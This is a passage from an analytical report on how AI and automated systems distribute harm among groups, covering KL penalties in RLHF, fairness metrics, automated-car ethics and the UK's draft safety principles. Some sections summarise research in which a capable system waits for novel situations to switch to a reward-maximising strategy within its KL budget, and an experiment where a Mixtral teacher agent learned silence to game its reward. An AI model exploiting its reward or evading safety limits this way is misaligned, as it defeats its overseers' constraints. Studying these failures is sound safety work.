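The unit is the *nat*. For a harm of 1 in 10,000 and a budget of 1 nat, the equation has no tidy solution, but trial and error leads to *x* ≈ 0.1555:

0.1555 × ln(1,555) + 0.8445 × ln(0.8445/0.9999) ≈ 1.143 − 0.143 = 1.00

A limit of 1 nat therefore allows the probability of the harm to rise from 0.01% to about 15.5%, more than 1,500 times the base rate. The table shows the same calculation for other limits.

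| Limit on how far the system may move | Highest rate that a 1-in-10,000 harm can reach |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1, or best of 10 | 0.1% |
| KL of 0.1 nats | 2.3% |
| KL of 1 nat | 15.5% |
| KL of 1.4 nats | 21% |
| KL of 9.2 nats | 100% |

The table includes a row for 1.4 nats because Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-*n* never moves further from the base policy than ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 nats for *n* = 10. Researchers had often treated this upper bound as the exact distance. Two systems can thus be equally far from the base policy in KL divergence while one limits the harm to 0.1% and the other allows 21%.

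These are upper limits, and training pushes a system towards them only if its reward favours the harmful outcome. A modest preference can be enough. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. To get from 1 in 10,000 to 15.5%, a harmful answer needs a score about 7.5β above the alternatives. If β is 0.1, that is a gap of 0.75, which corresponds to a reward model predicting that people would prefer the harmful answer 68% of the time. Raters could easily have such a preference when the answer harms a group they didn't belong to or didn't think about.

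Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy while being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, the KL penalty works. Errors in the two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also found a high-scoring string of text that the base policy would almost never write, and calculated that producing it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence. By comparison, raising the frequency of a harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1% adds only about 0.04 nats. The penalty is therefore good at preventing gibberish but does little to stop uncommon human mistakes from becoming more frequent.

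Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a stricter penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which squares the changes in probability and so penalizes a large jump in a rare action far more. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Any system allowed 2.3 nats of KL divergence could raise the probability of the 1-in-10,000 harm to 32%, whereas a system allowed a chi-squared divergence of 9 could raise it only to 3%. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the situations a system gets itself into, not just its actions. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF, limits that covered situations led to better real outcomes than limits on actions alone.

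### Close to people, or close to a model of people?

All of these limits measure distance from a base policy, so what they protect depends on that policy, which is often already some way from human behaviour. Lambert notes that the reference is usually a model that has been through instruction training, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically resets the reference to a more recent model. If three successive stages each stayed within a tenfold cap of their own starting point, the final model could still produce some harm 1,000 times as often as the original. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty, arguing that such models move far from their starting point anyway. Its reward comes from checking final answers, which is harder to exploit than a reward model. *Learning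 a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a suitably cautious reward model gave better results without a KL penalty than with one. Developers may have good reasons for these choices, but a user can't assume that a current chatbot is within any particular distance of human behaviour.

Even a base policy that only imitates people can differ from them in ways that matter. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a familiar example from robotics, in which a slightly misaligned grasp puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, so its next action is more or less a guess. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some tasks, simple imitators make exponentially larger errors in use than in training.

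Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a more general objection in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. A good imitator in a new situation is uncertain what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. Suppose nurses never give a certain drug to infants, but the imitator, having seen few infants, puts the chance at 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 built on this imitator could give the drug once in 1,000 cases. This is ten times the imitator's rate, so the per-group bound still holds. But the bound was valuable because it ruled out anything nurses never do to a group such as infants, and it no longer does.

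Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem gets worse when a capable system tries to raise its reward. In an unprecedented situation, an open-minded imitator is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. The system can therefore wait for such a situation and then switch to a simple strategy with nearly the highest possible reward. The switch adds a modest one-off amount to the KL divergence from the imitator, and following the strategy from then on adds almost nothing. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. The proof concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run.

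Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows a milder version of this failure in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, starting from the open language model Mixtral, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral also played the student. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each whole conversation. It learned that if the teacher said nothing, the student often said nothing either, and that silence earned a neutral score of 0.5, which was safer than talking. So it used most of its budget early to fall silent, and staying silent then used little more. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stonewall their students even that often. When another model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the 20-nat agent 88.7%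 of the time. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it.

### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. A *pessimistic* imitator considers several models of what the person might do that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of a nurse giving the drug at 2%, 0.1% and zero, the pessimistic imitator assigns zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close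 to the person. Requests for help become rarer over time. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

Later work has made parts of this idea more practical. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations when some mistakes are permanent. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent can tell how similar two situations are, and the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. The guarantee also covers only total reward, so a system could match its mentor's total while shifting losses from one group to another.

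*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) replaces the mentor with other models. The method draws an answer from one of several models at random and is likely to accept it only if enough of the others could also have given it. If there are five models and the designer trusts that at least three are safe, an answer that only one model could produce is never accepted. If no answer passes after a set number of attempts, the system declines to answer.

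An AI system that asks a human or declines to act when a situation looks unfamiliar will probably do so more often for people whose cases are rare in its data, such as patients with rare conditions or applicants with unusual careers. Waiting for a human may be better for them than a confident mistake, but it is still a disadvantage, and a designer who counts only wrong answers will miss it.

### Mistakes that people can expect

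Human-like errors are also easier to guard against, because people have had a long time to get used to them. Cyclists slow down at junctions because they know drivers look for cars and can miss bicycles, and pharmacists check prescriptions for misplaced decimal points. The UK's draft principles for automated cars include predictable driving for much the same reason. A machine that made fewer mistakes could still cause more harm if it made them in unusual situations, because nobody would be guarding against them there.

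*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in settings such as healthcare and criminal justice, where a person reviews an AI system's advice and then decides. To do this well, the person has to learn when the system tends to fail. An update can make the system more accurate overall and still make that knowledge out of date. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), reports experiments in three high-stakes domains, where standard training methods did not produce *compatible* updates, meaning updates that fit what users had already learned. It proposes retraining the system with a penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Developers could then choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility, and some updates achieved a good deal of both.

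In a hypothetical hospital, a program misreads 100 out of 1,000 scans, all of them blurred. The radiologist has learned to reread blurred scans and catches 90 of the mistakes, so 10 get through. An update cuts the program's mistakes to 50, but they are now on sharp scans, which she has learned to trust. All 50 get through, five times as many as before, even though the program makes half as many mistakes.

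These experiments are old by the standards of AI, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which model gives the advice. The results support keeping a system's behaviour stable more than making it human-like. The radiologist knew how the old program failed, and that knowledge would have been just as useful if no human had ever failed that way. Human-like errors have an advantage when a machine first replaces people, because everyone is used to how people fail. That advantage should shrink as users learn how a consistent machine fails, unless the developer changes the system every few weeks.

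Predictability also helps some groups more than others. A cyclist can slow down, and a woman who knows that doctors often miss heart disease in women can insist on a test. An exam candidate who knows that markers dislike a certain style of handwriting may be able to change it, but a loan applicant can't easily move to a different postal district. Even for people who can protect themselves, doing so takes time and causes worry. A pattern of errors may look tolerable partly because its victims have been working around it for years.

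### Mistakes that people don't make

If a person will still check the machine's work, there is a strong reason to want its errors to differ from human ones. Suppose a doctor misses 10 cancers in 100. A program that imitates the doctor perfectly misses the same 10, so adding it as a second reader catches no more cancers. If a worse program missed 12, independently of the doctor, both would miss only about 1.2 cancers. If the program's 12 never overlapped with the doctor's 10, the pair would miss none.

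Independent errors can also produce more false alarms. If the doctor and the program each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and the hospital follows up every flag, independent errors mean that 9.75% of healthy women are called back, compared with 5% if the errors were identical. The hospital could instead send disagreements to a third reader, but that adds work. The benefit of independent errors also disappears when the program replaces the doctor, since nobody remains to catch the 12.

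The same reasoning applies to consensus sampling and the pessimistic imitator, safeguards that treat disagreement between models as a warning. If all the models have learned the same human mistake from the same records, they will agree on it, and the system will proceed without human input. Keeping close to human behaviour therefore protects against strange new errors but makes old ones harder to notice, which is worst for the groups those old errors already harm.

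Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between jobs. A useful trial would give reviewers one of two equally accurate programs, only one of which makes errors that match people's, and count the mistakes that still reach each group after review. It would have to run for months, because the benefit of familiar errors should be greatest in the first weeks. It would also need an arm with no reviewer, to represent full automation. To be 95% confident that a rare harm occurs less than once in 10,000 decisions, a tester would need about 30,000 decisions without a single case for each group.

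## The case for deliberately changing who bears the errors

Staying close to human behaviour is attractive only if the human pattern of errors is tolerable. People who want to change the pattern argue that it often comes from injustice, and that a machine which copies it prolongs the injustice. They add that designers who knowingly keep the pattern can't use the excuses available to the people who made the original mistakes.

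### Copying an unjust record

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson (2019) argues that every forecast, whether by a judge or a program, relies on the future resembling the past, so forecasts in an unequal society carry its inequalities forward. She is writing about programs that help American courts estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs predict arrests instead, because nobody has a full record of crimes. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things" but hardly ever arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore a real warning sign in a white man but weak evidence of danger in a Black man. A program that ignored race would rate the two men as equally dangerous.

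Mayson distinguishes this kind of distortion from cases where the record is accurate and the groups differ because society has deprived one of them of resources and opportunity. The distinction matters for reallocation because only distortion produces errors in the ordinary sense. If people in one group repay fewer loans because employers underpay them, a lender who predicts this correctly has made no mistake but still adds to the injustice.

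Mayson would stop predicting events as uninformative as "any arrest" and, where prediction is reliable, would respond to a high score with support instead of restraint. The errors would still affect the same people but do much less damage. A harmless defendant wrongly given a high score can lose months of freedom if the court jails people with high scores, but loses almost nothing if the court offers them a lift to their next hearing. She does not recommend adjusting the programs until every racial group gets the same rate of high scores. If the arrest data are distorted, usually nobody knows by how much, so any correction is a guess. If the groups really differ, a program that doesn't account for the difference will miss more crimes in the group with the higher rate, and most of the victims will belong to that group too.

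Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, contrasts formal equality, which means treating people alike if they are alike at the moment of decision, with substantive equality, which means removing the social hierarchies that make people unequal. A university that admits students strictly on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality but reproduces the inequalities of the schools those students attended. Green wants reformers to reduce both the disparities that exist before a decision and the harm it does to people judged unfavourably.

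Mayson and Green support changing who bears the harm, but not by adjusting error rates alone. Anyone using their arguments to defend Option C, the equal-risk car, must also show that the designer can't make deeper reforms. This is plausible for a carmaker, which can set a braking distance but can't rebuild a city's crossings. The argument also depends on how each pattern of harm arose. Pedestrians suffer worse injuries than drivers partly because they have no car body to protect them, which isn't an injustice in the way discriminatory policing is.

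### Excuses that designers don't have

Drivers' mistakes are easier to excuse because they have a second or less to react, and doctors' because they may be at the end of a night shift. Goodall (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, expects automated cars to crash occasionally even if every component works perfectly. But their computers can predict several possible paths and choose the one with the least damage or the lowest chance of a collision. In an interview on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the philosopher Patrick Lin calls a human driver's swerve a reflex, but describes programming a car's response as "pre-scripting the accident". An article from the center concludes that programmers bear more responsibility for bad outcomes because they have time to get the decision right.

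The argument has three steps:

1. People are less to blame for a harmful mistake if they lacked the time, information or ability to avoid it.
2. Designers who reproduce the mistake have time, often have data on who will be hurt, and may be able to prevent it.
3. The original excuse therefore doesn't cover the reproduction, even if the injuries are identical.

Lin writes in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that autonomous cars will need to replicate human decision-making or do better. If the argument from excuses is right, replication is enough only where doing better is impossible or too costly. For example, when a parked van hides a child from the car's sensors, the excuse that applies to a human driver still applies.

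Keeping the pattern is also a choice, so a manufacturer that could build any of the four cars and sells Option A has to give its reasons. It may have good ones, such as that it lacks the authority to move the risk or that Option B would harm 2.5 more people in cars. A manufacturer that chooses Option B also has to give its reasons, because it too had time to think about the passengers.

### How people actually judge machines

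Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, tested whether people do hold machines to a different standard. They gave 5,904 people in the United States short scenarios and randomly varied whether a human or a machine acted. In most of the scenarios, participants rated how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was. Hidalgo and colleagues then fitted the same formula separately to the ratings of humans and of machines, with every rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

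wrongness = B₁ × harm + B₂ × intention + B₃ × harm × intention

Hidalgo and colleagues also allowed for some participants judging more severely than others. In one version of the results, moving from no harm to extreme harm in a completely unintentional case added about 0.37 to the wrongness of a machine's action and 0.21 to a human's (B₁). Intention mattered more for humans. When harm was extreme, moving from no intention to full intention added about 0.40 for a human and 0.20 for a machine. They summarise this by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

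The car accident scenarios fit the argument from excuses. When a tree fell or a person jumped in front of the car, participants were more willing to excuse a human driver than an automated one. But they judged humans more harshly than machines for discriminating in hiring, admissions and promotions, and gave humans more credit for correcting a bias. The public may therefore be relatively tolerant of machines that copy human errors in the fields where the argument from injustice is strongest.

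These findings are rough because participants read stories about machines rather than dealing with real ones, and because the formula treats harm and intention as fixed inputs even though people's perception of both changed with who was acting. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption". Other experiments found smaller differences. In the three studies of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants often blamed machine drivers about as much as human drivers in similar roles. Earlier research had found that people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated that experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction.

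Even a perfect replication would not establish what designers ought to do. Hidalgo and colleagues say their book describes how people judge machines, not how people should judge them. People who condemn a machine for an accident may have noticed that its designers lacked a driver's excuses. Or they may share the bias that leads some people to reject a diagnostic program more accurate than their doctor. A carmaker can use these experiments to predict public anger, but has to decide separately whether the anger is justified.

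### Equal error rates and an unequal record

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) explain in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* why requiring equal error rates for every group can leave an unjust pattern intact. The table shows a hypothetical employer that trains a hiring program on its managers' past decisions. Both groups have the same number of applicants and of qualified applicants.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
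|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants the managers hired | 60 | 30 |
| Managers' hires whom the program rejects | 6 of 60 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Managers' rejections whom the program hires | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Applicants the program hires | 58 | 34 |

The program disagrees with the managers equally often in both groups, so it passes a test called *equalized odds*. Yet it hires 58% of one group and 34% of the other. Reducing its errors would widen this gap, because a program that copied the managers perfectly would hire 60% and 30%. If the managers hired all 50 qualified applicants in Group 1 plus 10 unqualified ones, but only 30 of the 50 qualified applicants in Group 2, a perfect copy would wrongly reject 20 qualified people, all from Group 2. An audit against the managers' decisions would find no errors.

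Wachter and colleagues call a fairness metric *bias-preserving* if a system that reproduces the recorded answers exactly will always satisfy it. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, 13 meet this definition. Mathematicians have proved that imperfect systems usually can't satisfy several of these metrics at once, but a perfect copy of the record satisfies them all. The metrics are still useful for detecting bias that a program adds to the record. They also make more sense when the record is reliable, as it might be if the employer had trained the program on a sound test of everyone's ability.

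A *bias-transforming* metric is one that a perfect copy of human decisions may fail. The simplest is *demographic parity*, which requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. Here the employer would have to hire the same percentage of each group, however its managers had hired. A more flexible version requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. Someone then has to decide which differences between groups may justify different rates, and Wachter and colleagues think this decision should be explicit and open to challenge.

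These metrics can do harm too. If a bank gave loans to equal shares of two groups without considering their incomes, it could push poorer borrowers into bankruptcy and increase the inequality it meant to reduce. But parity is easier to check than error rates once a system is in use, because the bank can always count how many people it accepted in each group. To learn whether it was wrong to refuse people, it would have to lend to some of them anyway.

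*Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the injustice for each person. In its fictional example, a bank's program gives a woman, Amina, a 30% chance of repaying a mortgage. A second model estimates that her chance would be 97% in a "fair world", where gender had no effect on repayment. Her privilege score is the difference, −0.67. But the bank could say that part of the gap comes from her career, which it considers a legitimate reason to rate her a higher credit risk. Whether it is legitimate is a moral question. The estimate also depends on a diagram of what gender influences, and that diagram may be wrong.

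### Four targets for a new pattern

If we reject the human pattern of errors, we still have to decide what should replace it. Let *p* be the harm to people on foot and *c* the harm to people in cars, per 100 million miles. We assume that the two groups are the same size and that all harms are equally severe. The table shows how the car designs from the first section score on four possible targets: A (*p* = 3, *c* = 2), B (0, 4.5), C (2.6, 2.6) and D (0.8, 4.0). The lowest number in each row marks the best design for that target.

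| Target | Quantity to minimise | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | *p* + *c* | 5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 | B |
| Equal risk | max(*p*, *c*) − min(*p*, *c*) | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | 3.2 | C |
| Least harm to the worst-off group | max(*p*, *c*) | 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | C |
| Extra weight for the worse off, with *w* = 1.4 | *w* × max(*p*, *c*) + min(*p*, *c*) | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.24 | 6.4 | A |

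The last target is a simple form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The weight *w* sets how much more. With *w* = 1, the formula is total harm, and Option B is best. Option A becomes better than Option B when 3*w* + 2 is less than 4.5*w*, which is true above about *w* = 1.33. Above *w* = 1.5, Option C is best. A designer who gives no weight to the human shares can therefore still arrive at Option A by caring moderately more about whichever group is worse off. Option D is not best at any weight of 1 or more.

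The result also depends on who counts as worse off. The table gives the extra weight to whichever group suffers more harm under the new design, which under Options B and D is people in cars. It could instead go to pedestrians, because human drivers harm them more often. The formula then becomes *w* × *p* + *c*, and Option B is best at every weight from 1 upwards, since it harms no pedestrians. Two designers who both give priority to the worse off could therefore disagree about whether to move harm towards people in cars or away from them. Lin offers another reason to favour people outside the car in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, where he suggests it would be reasonable to put cyclists' safety above drivers', on the principle that whoever brings a new risk into society should bear it.

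In other fields, the targets can conflict. Suppose a hospital can afford one improvement to its cancer-screening software. It could prevent 10 missed cancers in a large group that the software already serves well, or 4 in a small group that it serves badly. Under the least-total-harm target, the hospital would help the large group, even though this widens the gap. A designer who gives each missed cancer in the small group more than 2.5 times the weight of one in the large group would help the small group instead. Agreeing that the hospital need not preserve the old pattern of errors doesn't settle which group it should help.

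### The levelling-down objection

A car can meet the equal-risk target without making anyone safer, which is a serious defect. A car that harms 3 people on foot and 3 in cars has a gap of zero, just like Option C, but it harms one more person in a car than Option A does and just as many pedestrians. This is *levelling down*, which means reaching equality only by making the better-off group worse off. Jackson, Mississippi did something similar when it was ordered to desegregate its public swimming pools and closed them all.

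Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that common fairness methods can close a gap between groups by making one worse off without helping the other. Their example, loosely based on the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, is software that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. In numbers invented for this report, the software catches 60 of every 100 future cancers in Black patients and 80 in white patients. Its designers lower the threshold for Black patients and catch 70, but lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. They can close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the software catches only 70 of their cancers too. Ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer then get no warning, and no Black patient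 benefits.

Designers may make the better-served group worse off without intending to. They usually look for the most accurate system that also meets an equality requirement. Changing the system's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions. Worsening some of them in the better-served group therefore often loses less accuracy than improving more decisions in the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the gaps between groups shrank partly because the better-off group did worse. Developers can easily overlook this because fairness reports often give only the gap and not the result for each group.

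The objection is strong against anyone who cares only about equality, but few people do. Option C is not levelling down, because although it harms 0.6 more people in cars than Option A, it harms 0.4 fewer pedestrians. Minimising total harm or weighted harm never favours levelling down, because any extra harm counts against the design. The worst-off target does not rule out levelling down, since it treats a design that harms 3 people in each group as no worse than one that harms 3 in one group and 2 in the other. It needs a second rule for ties, such as choosing the design with the lower total.

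Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of demanding equality, so that designers gain nothing by making the better-off group worse off. In a test on a standard income dataset, this approach raised women's rate of favourable decisions to the men's level without lowering the men's rate, though it reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. For the cars, the equivalent is a ceiling on harm to each group. With a ceiling of 3, only Options A and C qualify, and Option A has the lower total. With a ceiling of 4, Option D also qualifies and has the lowest total. The choice of option therefore depends heavily on the ceiling, which is no easier to justify than a weight.

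Levelling down may occasionally be defensible as a temporary tactic. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to everyone while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could withhold good performance from a company's main customers until the company fixed its product for everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this could work, but doubt that such justifications often apply to machine learning. The tactic would be hard to defend in cancer screening, where the delay could kill people.

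### New victims

Another objection is that moving harm creates new victims. Option B harms 2.5 more people in cars than Option A, and the family of an injured passenger could point to the decision that caused the injury. The pedestrians it spares will probably never know they would have been hurt. On this view, a benefit to unknown people can't justify injuring someone who would otherwise have been safe.

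If the objection to creating new victims is about individuals, it would rule out all automated cars, including those that cut harm in half for every group. Even Option A brakes and turns at different moments from a human driver, so it injures some people who would have been safe with a human at the wheel. The victims of keeping the old pattern could also be identified. After a crash, engineers could replay it with Option B's software and might find that the pedestrian would have lived. She would then be as identifiable as the passenger, but nobody has much reason to run that test.

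The objection is stronger when it concerns a group's level of risk. People in cars can complain that Option B makes them less safe than they were with human drivers, for the benefit of others. They can't make this complaint about Options C and D, although both harm more of them than Option A does. Compensation might answer the complaint about Option B, as Fletcher suggested for unequal risks, but it is a poor remedy for a death.

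When the number of jobs or places is fixed, someone may have to lose, and Wachter and colleagues accept that it may be the groups who have traditionally benefited. If the employer above has 90 jobs and can now identify all 100 qualified applicants, at least 10 of them will miss out, compared with 20 under the old managers. If it hires 45 from each group, it rejects 5 qualified people from Group 1, all of whom the managers would have hired. It could instead hire all 50 qualified applicants from Group 1 and 40 from Group 2. It would then reject no qualified person whom the managers would have hired, but all 10 rejections would fall on the group that the managers had treated unfairly.

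## The case for improving matters while leaving no group worse off

In driving and diagnosis, a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people can lower the risk to everyone at once. Hiring is different, because an employer with 90 jobs and 100 qualified applicants must reject at least ten of them. Under the no-group-worse-off rule, designers may redistribute errors as they like, provided that no group faces a higher risk from the machine than it faced from people.

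### A ceiling for each group

In the first section's invented table, average drivers harm 6 people on foot and 4 in cars per 100 million miles. If neither group may suffer more harm than that, only Option B is ruled out. Choosing among Options A, C and D requires another principle, and a designer who minimises total harm would pick Option D, with 4.8 harms. Option B would have caused 4.5, so the rule results in 0.3 more harms per 100 million miles.

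This applies the economic idea of a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, to the risks of groups instead of the fortunes of individuals. The usual alternative is the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a change is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Option B passes that test easily, since it spares 6 pedestrians and harms only 0.5 more people in cars. But the test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers, and pedestrians have no obvious way to compensate people in cars.

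The rule partly meets the concerns behind both anchoring and reallocation. People who planned around their old level of risk keep the protection they relied on, and a manufacturer needs less authority to make everyone safer than to trade one group's injuries for another's. Nobody has to preserve pedestrians' 60% share of the harm, which no legislature chose. The problem of authority returns below the ceilings, though, because somebody has to decide, for example, whether to move from Option A to Option D, which spares 2.2 pedestrians and harms 2 more people in cars.

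We also have to choose whether to measure risk per mile or per year. Option A halves the harm per mile, but if cheap driverless rides made traffic grow by 150%, pedestrians would suffer 7.5 harms in the time they used to suffer 6.

### Britain's draft principles

Britain may soon apply a similar rule to self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a car can safely drive itself. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles*, which closed on 9 September. No final text had appeared by early December. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the statement as a draft on 27 November. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of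 safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would submit the final version for approval in 2027.

The draft keeps the Act's standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. RoSPA had argued that this should be "a floor, not a ceiling", with automated cars expected to do better. The government replied to such suggestions that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. A planned United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, and requiring more could delay cars that ministers expect to make the roads safer.

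Under Principle 6, cars should improve road safety "for all" and minimise risk to their occupants and everyone else, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than a ban on any increase. It might allow Option B, which raises the risk to people in cars by 12.5%, because total harm falls by 55% and the government has not explained what an increase must be proportionate to. That could be the group's previous risk, the benefit to others, or the size of the group. Elsewhere in the consultation, the government sets a stricter aim, that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but this aim is not one of the ten principles.

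According to the government's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*, many respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted more than either version. They thought driverless cars should make every group of road users safer, not just improve the average. Of the 59 who answered a question about a principle of equality and fairness, 85% supported it. The respondents were not a cross-section of the public, since 65 of the 80 responses to the call came from organisations, none of them a disability group.

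Principle 10 calls for comparison with careful drivers in similar places and circumstances, which affects the ceilings. If such drivers harm 3 people in each group, as the first section supposed, Option D fails. Options A and C remain, and A has the lower total. A stricter baseline can therefore lead designers back to the car that keeps average drivers' shares of harm. This baseline is also hard to measure, because ordinary crash records cover drivers of every kind, and one respondent doubted that anyone could identify the careful ones.

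Principle 5 requires cars to behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly. This matters to the rule because an odd manoeuvre can endanger people the car never touches. Another respondent warned that an overcautious automated car might make human drivers more aggressive. If one overtakes it and hits a cyclist, cyclists are worse off, but the crash may not appear in the automated car's record.

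The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trial fleets are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A fair benchmark is difficult to set because safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Crash figures also arrive too late to help a minister who must authorise a car before it goes into service. Officials will instead look at behaviour, such as how well the car anticipates hazards, and report on outcomes every year. This may work for safety in general, but it makes Principle 6 hard to enforce at the start, because a car could satisfy an examiner on every test drive while passing cyclists slightly closer than it passes vans.

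The draft also drew on public workshops, described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Researchers brought together 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate sessions. The share of those surveyed who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Participants accepted it only once they understood that it set a higher standard than average driving. The researchers did not recruit a representative sample, and they acknowledge that a chart presenting the benchmark as a "golden standard" may have increased support.

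Most of the drivers thought that most motorists were already careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A standard of careful and competent driving therefore sounds like the present level of safety to many drivers, but like a considerable improvement to many non-drivers.

### Testing each ceiling before release

A designer can build ceilings into the training process itself. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, proposed *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Applied to the no-group-worse-off rule, such an algorithm works as follows:

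1. For each group *i*, the designer defines *gᵢ* as the model's rate of harm minus the human rate. The constraint is that *gᵢ* must not be above zero.
2. The algorithm splits its data in two and uses the first part to find a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to meet every constraint.
3. It tests the candidate on the second part, calculating an upper confidence limit for each *gᵢ*.
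4. If every limit is zero or less, it returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee for each group is

P(the algorithm returns a model with *gᵢ* > 0) ≤ δ

where the designer chooses δ, often 0.05. Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on predictions of students' grades, with a limit on bias between men and women, and on insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

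The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular model. If the algorithm were run on many fresh sets of data, at most 5% of the runs would release a model that exceeds a given ceiling. This does not mean that a released model is 95% likely to be safe, because if nearly all the candidates were harmful, most of those released might be too. The guarantee also no longer holds if the people the model is used on differ from those in the data.

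Checking that a small group is not left worse off takes a surprising amount of data. The table applies an exact binomial test with δ = 0.05 to a case where human recruiters wrongly reject 10% of a group's qualified applicants and new software would wrongly reject 5%.

| Qualified applicants from the group in the test data | Most wrong rejections that still pass | Chance that the software passes |
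|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 84 | over 99% |

With fewer than 29 applicants, even software that made no mistakes would fail. With 100, software that halves the group's errors still fails more often than it passes. The method performs worse than these figures suggest, because they are based on a human error rate of exactly 10%, and that rate is usually an estimate too.

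Because a model has to pass a test for every group, adding groups makes the algorithm more likely to reject a good model but no more likely to release a harmful one. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all 20 tests for 20 groups only 12% of the time.

Option D would almost always fail the test, however much data its designers collected. It harms exactly 4 people in cars, which is the ceiling, and a model at the ceiling passes a test with δ = 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The designers would have to aim for fewer than 4 and probably accept more harm to pedestrians.

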